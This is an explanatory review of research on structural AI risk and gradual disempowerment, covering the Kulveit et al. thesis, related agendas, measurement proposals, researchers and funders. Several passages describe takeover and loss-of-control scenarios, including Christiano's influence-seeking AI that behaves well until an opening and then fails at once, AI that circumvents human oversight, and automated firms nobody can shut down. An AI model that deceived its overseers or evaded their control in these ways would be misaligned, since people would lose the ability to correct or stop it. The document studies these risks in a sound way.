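# Research on structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment: agendas, neglectedness and tractability

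## What do "structural AI risk" and "gradual disempowerment" mean?

Structural AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm by changing a society's incentives, institutions and balance of power, rather than through a single malfunction or malicious act. Gradual disempowerment is its best-known form. The thesis is that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems replace the human work and decisions that all three have so far depended on, and that the loss could become permanent. Two political scientists set out the structural view of AI risk in 2019, and a group of AI researchers introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. The field is small, and its members still disagree about how likely the danger is and whether anyone can do much about it.

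### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy used to sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, for example by making a deepfake to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out harms that are neither intended by anyone nor caused by a faulty system.

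Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which works only while each state is confident that it could strike back after being attacked. If AI became good enough at finding an adversary's hidden missiles and submarines in sensor data, states would lose that confidence, and in a crisis even a purely defensive government would have a reason to strike early. A war could follow even if every AI system worked as designed and no autonomous weapon took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this is. They offered the European railways before the First World War as a historical parallel. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one reading helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

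As a rough test, a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would not remove it. A more careful engineer might have prevented the car crash, and the deepfake would not exist without its forger. But in the deterrence case, the pressure to strike first would remain even if any one general or minister were replaced.

The categories overlap. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. "Structure" is perhaps better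 understood as a way of looking further back along the causal chain than as a separate class of events, so nobody can simply count structural incidents as they would count crashes.

Official assessments now use a similar scheme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It is a review of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report places "loss of control" under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. Gradual disempowerment fits this scheme badly because it would be a loss of control without a malfunction. It also doesn't quite match what the report means by autonomy, which mostly concerns individuals. For example, the report cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at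 spotting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support. Gradual disempowerment concerns the ability of whole populations to change what their economies, states and cultures do.

### The argument step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the case at length, and a version appeared later that year in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper starts from the premise that large institutions serve people tolerably well. In its own *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, points out that humanity has on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under those institutions, despite wars and pollution.

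Institutions serve people partly because of explicit control, which people exercise deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put at least as much weight on what this field calls implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, service and consent. A company has to offer wages and conditions that somebody will accept. A government that wants revenue and soldiers has reason to keep its population healthy, educated and not too angry. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and no law protects it.

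The CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. A technology firm starts selling robots and AI agents that can make hammers and run the office faster and far more cheaply than people can. The owner would rather keep the staff, but a rival buys the machines, and because most customers want the cheapest hammer, Hammer Co. must buy them too or close. The case is structural because the owner's goodwill may delay the change at one firm by a few months but does not alter the outcome for the industry.

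Early on, this does not look like a loss of control. 80,000 Hours stress that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI will succeed, which is why others will copy them. The problem appears later, when a board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence inside the companies that build AI. Agents begin by assisting the research staff. As the agents grow in number and ability, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck, and competition pushes the company to hand those over too, including safety assessments and deployment decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, think this process is well under way and forecast that it will continue until no human remains in the loop.

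Both kinds of influence weaken once Hammer Co. has replaced its staff. Implicit alignment weakens first, because nobody on the factory floor can strike, resign or refuse to sign a false safety certificate. Explicit control weakens more slowly. The former employees have less to spend, and the factory sells more of its hammers to building firms that have also automated, so human shoppers' preferences have less effect on what it makes. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions have never rewarded exactly what people want, and that human staff often soften the difference by hesitating or being lenient with a customer. AI systems may pursue the rewarded outcome more aggressively.

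The state used to collect income tax on Hammer Co.'s payroll, and the revenue now comes from the owners of the machines. Kulveit told CBS News that states need their citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight. He compared a state that runs on AI to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most people's taxes. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Automating the jobs of tax officials and soldiers would remove another check on the state, because people in those jobs can refuse to carry out an order. Elections might go on as before, but in an example from 80,000 Hours, a new government could find that its officials do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what they do.

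Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Songs, news, religions and political ideas have always needed people to make them and pass them on, which has limited how much a culture can harm its members and still survive. That limit weakens if AI systems write most of the material, choose who sees it and make up a growing part of the audience. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, and so gain a tool that can also shift votes.

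Each of these changes alone would be a familiar policy problem that societies have ways to handle. Governments tax and regulate firms, voters remove governments, and journalists inform voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses would reinforce one another, because economic power shapes both politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and buy. In the hammer example, the company that supplies the machines now pays a large share of the country's taxes. Ministers listen to it more than to the former hammer makers, and it can afford to influence what the public reads about automation. Much of the thesis depends on this feedback. If the state still depended on citizens after the economy stopped depending on them, voters could tax the machines and share out the proceeds.

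The last claim is that the loss could become effectively irreversible. People often delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains or will return. The paper's shorthand measure of human agency runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but a low value describes only one moment, so it cannot establish that the loss is permanent. People might have no realistic way to restore their influence if they depend too heavily on AI. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered judgments from 272 specialists, expected people to lose track of a mass of interacting AI agents on which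 they rely so heavily that they cannot "just turn it off".

This argument is based on proposed mechanisms and depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI will replace people in most work rather than make them more productive. The second is that institutions have served people's interests more because they depended on people than because of law or habit. Critics dispute both.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

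Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live as comfortably as before or more so. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need.

To illustrate the difference with made-up figures, suppose that households direct 60 of the 100 units of spending in Hammer Co.'s country. Automation then grows the economy tenfold, to 1,000 units, and households spend 120, at unchanged prices. They are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 60% to 12%, and AI-run firms, which mostly trade with one another, decide what the country builds. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if those firms then bid up the price of land and energy until the 120 units buy less food and housing than the original 60 did.

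The distinction between relative and absolute loss also applies to politics and culture. Citizens lose influence in relative terms if they keep their rights and services but can no longer change policy, and in absolute terms if the state stops protecting them. In culture, a relative loss might mean that people still make music but hardly anyone hears it, while an absolute loss might mean that they live among ideas that harm them.

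Whether relative disempowerment alone would be a catastrophe depends on one's values. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them. The worry is that households with 12% of the spending and no other leverage would keep their standard of living only as long as whatever controls the other 88% keeps providing it.

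### How the thesis differs from AI takeover and power concentration

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursue goals of their own and seize control against the wishes of the people who run them. Technical alignment researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully follows its operator's goals.

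Some authors distinguish "active" from "passive" loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this distinction from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: in active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, while in passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts both as loss of control and cites Kulveit and colleagues for the gradual route. The passive form can lead to the active one. A company that has handed its safety assessments to AI agents has fewer people left who would notice an agent disobeying, and Pistillo and colleagues consider this handover a major driver of loss of control that policymakers should watch.

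Power concentration differs from gradual disempowerment in who ends up in charge. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. They might gain this power by using AI to seize an institution, by growing so rich that institutions no longer constrain them, or because everyone else can no longer see what is happening and organise against it. Under gradual disempowerment, even those who come out ahead may lose control, like the board that would do itself too much damage by overruling its AI systems.

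However, the two begin in much the same way. Hadshar too expects governments to lose their self-interested reason to look after citizens once AI companies supply most of the revenue, and she notes that strikes and uprisings have little force when people have no labour to withhold. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions* similarly argues that AI that does what its operators want gives them immense power by removing their need for other people. In the year the staff left Hammer Co., an observer could not tell whether the owner, a handful of AI suppliers or nobody would benefit in the end. In a forum post introducing her profile, Hadshar lists gradual disempowerment among the dynamics that feed power concentration, and reports that some of her colleagues regard AI takeover as just another form of power concentration. The distinction is still useful in practice because, as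 she observes, many proposed remedies help against only one of these dangers.

### Three tests for comparing problems

Even if the thesis is right, that doesn't show that more people should work on the problem. Much of the debate about this uses a framework that Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, sums up as looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. Importance is how much harm solving the problem would avert. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it and how little money it gets, relative to its size. Tractability is how much of the problem additional work can be expected to solve. This is hard to judge in a young field where, as Hadshar says of power concentration, so few people have tried anything.

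## How did the research agenda form, and what does it ask?

Judging whether a problem is tractable requires some idea of what there is to work on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural view of AI risk in February 2019, but a detailed list of projects took about six more years. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published it in May 2025. Most of the documents in between are arguments about what kind of problem structural risk is.

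### 2019 to 2021: defining the problem

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions, for instance by making attack easier than defence in cyberspace or by favouring large companies over small ones. They also asked how existing pressures shape what people do with AI, as competition did when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake. They wanted AI policy to bring in social scientists and historians, who often study bad outcomes that nobody intended, and to start early on international norms. They proposed no experiments or models. They acknowledged that norms are hard to establish, because countries need to agree on the problem and where to draw the line, and they need technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations.

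Five weeks later, in *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly, because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help her work out whom to vote for. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between easily measured goals and what people actually want, until measurable goals replaced human intentions in determining society's direction. Police forces, for example, would suppress complaints to lower their number. People would correct such failures for a while, but once the corrections became too complicated for them, they would hand the job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. He also described a more abrupt ending, in which AI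 systems that seek influence behave well until a war or a cyberattack gives them an opening, and then many fail at once.

Christiano's post already contains much of the later thesis, including the suggestion that there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. However, he presented both endings as consequences of failed technical alignment, so in his view the remedy is better alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues later disagreed, because they think the drift can happen even when every system does what its operator asked.

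In 2020, Allan Dafoe returned to the subject with an account of how AI governance research could do good. He argued that if the danger comes from one superintelligent system, effort should go to the few groups that might build it. If it comes from many ordinary changes in labour markets, surveillance and military power, opportunities to reduce it are just as widespread. One of his examples was "value erosion", in which competitors give up whatever reduces their performance, such as safety, privacy or equality. A reader objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help anyone win. He added that in a race, improving one contestant's chances worsens the others', so they all put more into winning than is good for the group.

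Dafoe also guessed that around 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than its written answers, such as trained experts, professional networks and credibility with eventual decision-makers. He pointed to the failed attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, where the outcome depended on personalities and diplomatic details that no one could have planned for years ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it makes progress hard to check, because it is difficult to tell whether an expert whose advice hasn't been needed yet will ever be needed.

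Andrew Critch and David Krueger took a more technical approach the same year in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They examined how existing areas of AI research might help or hurt humanity's chances of survival. They also treated many people delegating to many AI systems as a separate problem from getting one system to obey one person. One risk they described starts with unemployment caused by automation and progresses towards extinction.

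*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) then defined the structural idea more precisely. An agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end regardless of who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Anyone who wanted to keep one member away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plan.

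Critch applied this to an imagined "Production Web" of automated companies and told the story in several versions. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In one, the banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the strict ones relax theirs. Every version ends with companies that trade mainly with one another, that nobody can shut down, and that eventually use up the land, water and air people need. The ending stays the same because competition works as a control loop, in which slower producers drop out whoever they are. Critch noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to such loops. Because he wrote all the versions, the shared ending illustrates his concept but is not evidence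 that real economies behave this way.

The concept produced research questions. Critch asked how much competitive pressure an industry can tolerate, and what companies would have to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, suggested looking at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any particular firm will do. Critch also complained that there was almost no overlap between the people who thought technically about existential risk and those who studied systems of many interacting agents.

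Some readers replied that the companies in his story are misaligned with their shareholders, so ordinary alignment work would fix them. Critch answered that a board might tell a well-aligned automated chief executive to stop meeting with it, because the meetings slowed the company down and rival boards had already dropped theirs. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none can arrange it. He concluded that an additional researcher should work on bargaining between such companies, since the companies would pay for alignment anyway.

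### 2024 and 2025: frameworks and lines of response

By 2022 the governance researcher Sam Clarke was treating structural causes and agent-agnostic processes as essentially the same idea. His *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also warned that a category for risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Later work borrowed methods from the study of complex systems, where interactions produce results that nobody could predict by studying the parts separately. Pilditch (2024) used this approach in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* to ask how a society comes to depend on an AI system. He thought researchers neglected this stage in favour of what happens afterwards.

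Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorted structural risks by where the causal chain starts. Antecedent structural causes are social, as when a company in a race releases a model before testing it properly. Antecedent system causes come from the technology itself. Kilian's example is a drug-discovery system that people repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons in under six hours, which lowers the barrier for anyone with bad intentions. He put deleterious feedback loops in a separate category because they can turn a manageable problem into an escalating one. For example, China's merging of civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted chip exports, which encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip industry. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", which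 limits how well the categories can sort real cases.

Kilian planned to map, simulate and game these dynamics, and a May 2025 revision proposed a Structural Risk Index as well. He traces three drivers (trust, power and incentives) from individuals and companies up to states and the world, and draws some of the links as a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow there means more of one thing leads to more of another, and a minus sign means it leads to less.

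A diagram like this shows which loops exist but not how strong they are, and the outcome depends on their strength. Suppose, with made-up figures, that automated firms lobby for a tax change worth 100 units to them and spend part of the gain on more lobbying. The diagram is the same whether each round brings in half as much as the one before, so that the total levels off at 200, or 10% more, so that it grows without limit. This problem also affects the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and it is the best reason to move from diagrams to simulations and data.

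Kulveit and colleagues set out four lines of response in January 2025. The first is to measure how much influence people have and how it is changing. The second is to limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI-generated revenue. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies and countries gain by getting round it. The third is to strengthen human influence directly, with faster democratic processes or AI delegates that represent a person's interests. The fourth, which they call ecosystem alignment, is to work out how a whole civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

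Kulveit and colleagues leave three research questions open: how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, beyond what thresholds that influence is critically compromised, and how to measure whether an intervention works. They also argue for studying societal systems together, because fixing a problem in one can worsen another. For example, taxing automated firms to support everyone else would replace lost income but make people dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. They call this "shifting the burden", and acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

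Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, followed in April 2025. It defines structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks often need individually tailored approaches, as well as new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. A leading AI company had therefore recognized structural risks but was largely leaving the work on them to others.

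### Douglas's list of projects

Douglas meant his May 2025 list for those others. He described it as broad and incomplete, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the items in 10 to 20 hours each. To get people started, he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. A later note on the list gives the count as seven.

Douglas first wanted research on how gradual disempowerment interacts with other dangers from AI. Explanations of the thesis usually hold every other problem fixed, but in reality disempowerment would happen alongside misaligned systems, attempted coups and AI that speeds up AI research. A remedy for one danger may worsen another. For example, he guessed that putting all AI development into one nationalised laboratory would reduce racing, and with it the risk of misalignment, but might make a coup more likely and leave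 citizens weaker against the state. Research has begun on some of these links, and Pistillo and colleagues connect the handover of work inside AI companies to loss of control. This research is still some way from the joint account Douglas wanted, which would let a reader vary the speed and strength of each danger and see which solutions still work.

He also worried that readers who reduced the thesis to competition would think that controlling competition solves the problem. He proposed imagining a world government strong enough to regulate every market, and asking which parts of the problem would remain. Officials inside it would still compete for favour, build coalitions and buy votes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another problem that might remain. It argues that when institutions pay attention to whatever causes the most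 outrage, careful human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more to AI, lose the skill to judge its decisions and eventually cannot contest them. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment in a world with highly capable AI. Supporting that ranking would require comparing the mechanism with competitive pressure, and each step needs its own test, such as whether officials who delegate more become worse at overruling the system.

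Some critics reject the thesis because they expect property rights to hold, so that people who own shares or land will keep their influence after they stop working. Douglas doubts this. He complains that secure ownership is just an assumption in many existing models, and asks for analyses that treat property rights and other social fundamentals as things that can weaken. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier paper, from 2018, in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future where AI multiplies until people cannot afford necessities and may be too weak to defend what they own. This gives a reason why ownership might fail at the end of the process, but an answer to Douglas would also have to explain what happens earlier, while courts, police and voters still have some interest in protecting owners.

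Douglas wanted historical studies of how power moved between groups, and of how particular technologies changed the balance of power and people's morals. In a related 2024 paper, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, MacInnes and colleagues argue that a seemingly beneficial technology can lower well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares three technological disasters and finds that in each, organisations drifted towards failure even while they completed their safety procedures. It argues that AI developers are drifting in the same way. But organisations that never have a disaster may drift just as often, so the comparison needs cases that ended well. The paper also concerns how organisations fail, whereas Douglas asked how whole groups gain and lose influence.

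The more technical part of the list starts with simulated civilisations. Researchers can now run experiments with hundreds of AI agents at once, and Douglas wanted to know how ideas spread through such groups, which ideas the interactions favour, and whether the agents can escape a bad arrangement that none of them can leave on its own. The last question is a version of Critch's problem of the boards that researchers can study experimentally. Some of this work had begun before Douglas wrote, and he thought that software to make the experiments easy would help as much as any single result. A small team could probably start on this research more quickly than on anything else on the list, although a society of AI agents may behave quite differently from one that also contains people.

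Hierarchical agency, the most abstract item, refers to wholes made of parts where both the whole and the parts act with some purpose, as a state and its citizens do. Douglas argues that influence runs in both directions, so looking at only the whole or only the parts is inadequate. Citizens vote for governments, but schools, media and laws also shape what citizens want, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interest. A healthy democracy needs both a constitution and a population that wants to keep it. Someone who looks only at the whole may conclude that there is no problem, since people are the civilisation and cannot lose control of themselves, while someone who looks only at the parts will want to give individuals more power, perhaps through more democracy.

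Douglas hoped for a mathematical theory, probably an extension of game theory, for combining agents into larger agents or splitting them up and seeing what happens to their goals. One test would be whether it could explain why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. This line of research shows the least progress, as Douglas expected. His best guess was that people would have to wait for early, well-aligned AI systems to solve the problem, and he feared that a solution could set off a scramble for power.

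The field also hasn't settled what it is aiming for. Kulveit and colleagues had written that nobody has a compelling picture of how people could keep meaningful influence while very capable AI is used throughout society. Douglas focused mainly on positive futures. He expected the most attractive ones to be the least feasible, and he wanted researchers to consider that the best future may be one without human-level AI. He also asked what the world would need to look like in two or three years for people to feel that things were going well, which is easier to check. Another item on the list, AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, has met with more scepticism.

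The project Douglas most wished he could do himself was about indicators. He thought rules that keep people in important roles were hopeless in the long run but crucial in the short run, and that they need a barrier a regulator can recognise. Kulveit and colleagues had already proposed tracking labour's share of American output, which has been about 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be significant. They wanted to measure AI's share separately from labour's and capital's. They also suggested tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the proportion of widely read or watched material that people created, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Several of these measures would also change if AI were simply useful. For example, a company that uses AI for most of its purchasing decisions may be as responsive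 to its owners as before.

### 2026: from naming the risk to measuring it

In 2026 the agenda advanced most on measurement, starting with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for what it calls situational disempowerment in real conversations with language models. This occurs when a person comes away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments that are not really their own. Relying on the AI, such as by following good advice about a tax form, does not count by itself. The paper begins to answer the first question that Kulveit and colleagues left open, because it gives researchers signs to look for in a transcript that distinguish displacement from help.

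The link from one conversation to a whole society is still a conjecture. *Who's in Charge?* proposes that teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work people would produce alone, and might still outcompete human-only teams because they are faster or better. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value. Testing this would require comparing the output of mixed and human-only teams, and then showing that the difference helps mixed teams in the market, or at least does not hurt them.

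In August 2026, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offered a formula for a person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation it is

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)].

V(alone) is how well the person could have done without the adviser, judged by their original goals. E[V(t)] is the expected value, judged by the same goals, of continuing from their position at time t after following the advice. If someone could have reached 100 units alone and can now expect 70, the index is 30. Under the paper's assumptions, the person's own ability to get what they want can fall as the adviser's influence grows, even though their goals have not changed.

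The formula lowers the index when the adviser is benevolent, so good treatment can offset lost control and hide relative disempowerment. The model also excludes the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants. That is left for future work, although the argument about culture depends heavily on it.

Measures for a whole population are less developed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale of human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society in which a thousand people decide everything could receive the same score as one in which everybody has a small say. An index of human influence would have to distinguish the two societies, because power is concentrated in the first.

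Among these 2026 papers, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* comes closest to setting a new agenda, though a narrower one. It applies the three research questions from Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. It suggests following the same institutions over many years, or forecasting from regular measurements, to notice a loss of human control before commanders have given up their authority. Yet it finds that even within the military the concept still lacks a formal definition, and it lists the thresholds among what researchers have yet to find. Without thresholds, a ministry that saw its indicator fall from one year to the next would not know whether it had decades to respond or had already waited too long.

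## Who does the research, and who pays for it?

Much of the research on gradual disempowerment still involves the six people who wrote the 2025 paper of that name. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, May 2026) names only four organisations that work on the risk or at least mention it. Two of them, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) and the AI Objectives Institute, include some of those six people. The other two, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, are on the list because they warn of "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for even basic tasks. The list is one reader's selection and is incomplete, but most of the organisations that could be added study a related problem, such as power concentration or the behaviour of many AI agents together.

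### The authors of the thesis

Jan Kulveit coordinates ACS at Charles University in Prague, and Nora Ammann, another of the six authors, is a member. The group draws on machine learning, information theory, network theory and ecology to study systems that contain both people and AI, according to Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence*. This background may explain why the thesis treats the economy, the state and culture as one connected system.

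David Duvenaud, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, has done the most to bring in people from other fields. In July 2025 he and his colleagues held a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", the stable states a society might settle into once AI can do most human work. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says he hoped the event would make people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that it might instead suggest that experts had the situation under control.

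The series held its third workshop in Berkeley in May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists its themes as political economy, the roles AI systems might take in society, and cultural and moral change. The speakers included Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, whose 2019 post anticipated much of the gradual disempowerment thesis. Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future".

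David Krueger, one of the six authors, has moved towards campaigning. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and its AI institute, Mila, and runs Evitable, a non-profit he founded. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and left in early 2024. He wanted to keep speaking in public, which the job did not allow, and he thought the institute's technical research and safety tests were inadequate to the risk. Evitable seeks enforceable international limits on what AI can do. In a January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger argued that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He therefore now spends much of his time trying to stop the race to build more capable AI, rather than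 working on how people could keep their influence if it continues.

Newcomers have mostly arrived through small groups and training programmes. Subramanyam Sahoo wrote *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* as a fellow of a mentorship scheme in Cambridge. A workshop on post-AGI science and society at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main-programme papers, but students now have somewhere to submit work on the subject. AHA Labs, a small group, focuses on gradual disempowerment. The group argues in *AI for Human Agency* that science has no reliable way to measure the process, and it plans to study failures of collaboration between people and AI in high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis.

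### Organisations working on neighbouring problems

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, focuses on power concentration and AI-enabled coups. Its researcher Tom Davidson also published critical notes on gradual disempowerment in 2025, and Duvenaud discussed politics after automation on its podcast. Researchers have not settled how these subjects fit together. Hadshar wishes people better understood how much deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and governments' falling dependence on their citizens each contribute to extreme power concentration.

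The Cooperative AI Foundation conducts and funds research on how AI agents deal with one another. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes dangers that appear only when many agents interact, such as collusion or a chain of reactions that destabilises a market. These risks are structural in the sense used here, because they can arise even when every agent does what its owner wants.

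Larger policy institutes tend to work on one part of the problem. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the Oxford programme where Allan Dafoe wrote a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on defence, published a paper in 2025 that listed systemic shifts in power as one of five hard national-security problems that very capable AI would create. In 2024 Convergence Analysis held Threshold 2030, a conference where economists and forecasters worked through scenarios for AI's effect on the economy. The Windfall Trust has compiled policy options for economic disruption from AI. The Collective Intelligence Project works on public participation, and in 2023 it helped Anthropic draft principles for a language model from the views of about 1,000 Americans.

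Some traditional foundations have also become interested. The Packard Foundation's *AI x Democracy* (2026) has chapters on unemployment, inequality, market concentration and political power. It overlaps a good deal with the gradual disempowerment thesis, although it starts from democracy rather than existential risk.

### Researchers inside AI companies

Anthropic has the closest ties to the thesis of any large AI company. *Who's in Charge?* drew on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, and the company published a summary of the paper on its site. Two of the paper's four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. According to Forethought's *Politics and power post-automation*, Duvenaud spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

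Google DeepMind has contributed mainly through research on multi-agent systems. Its paper *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from a network of specialised systems, with different tools and data, before any single system reaches that level. Safety tests of one model at a time could miss this. OpenAI's closest published work is on employment, including a 2023 estimate of which jobs language models could affect.

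Staff from these companies also join the academic discussion. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists twelve expected speakers for the event that followed the July 2025 workshop, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Smaller companies contribute too. CBS News interviewed Margaret Mitchell and Jay Chooi. Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, has co-written a paper on why people should stay involved in automated work. Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, ranks gradual disempowerment as his top worry.

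### The grant calls

Researchers outside AI companies depend heavily on philanthropists, who often invite proposals on a subject by a deadline and choose among them. An early example was the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which opened in 2024, before the term "gradual disempowerment" existed. In 2026, Forethought, an Oxford group, published *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which offered money, advice and practical help to people who wanted to start work on the same problem. Later that year, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offered larger sums than the Future of Life Institute had.

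The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* includes a strand called Human Empowerment.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was broader than the calls above. EA Funds, which pools donations, announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the new fund would replace its Long-Term Future Fund.

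| Funder | Deadline | Money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Reviews from July and October 2024 | Up to $4M in total; $100,000–$500,000 expected per project | Power concentration |
| Coefficient Giving | 25 January 2026 | Usually $200,000–$2M a year for a first grant | AI governance, for catastrophic risks |
| Forethought | 1 February 2026 | Contracts, seed funding or introductions to funders | Power concentration and AI-enabled coups |
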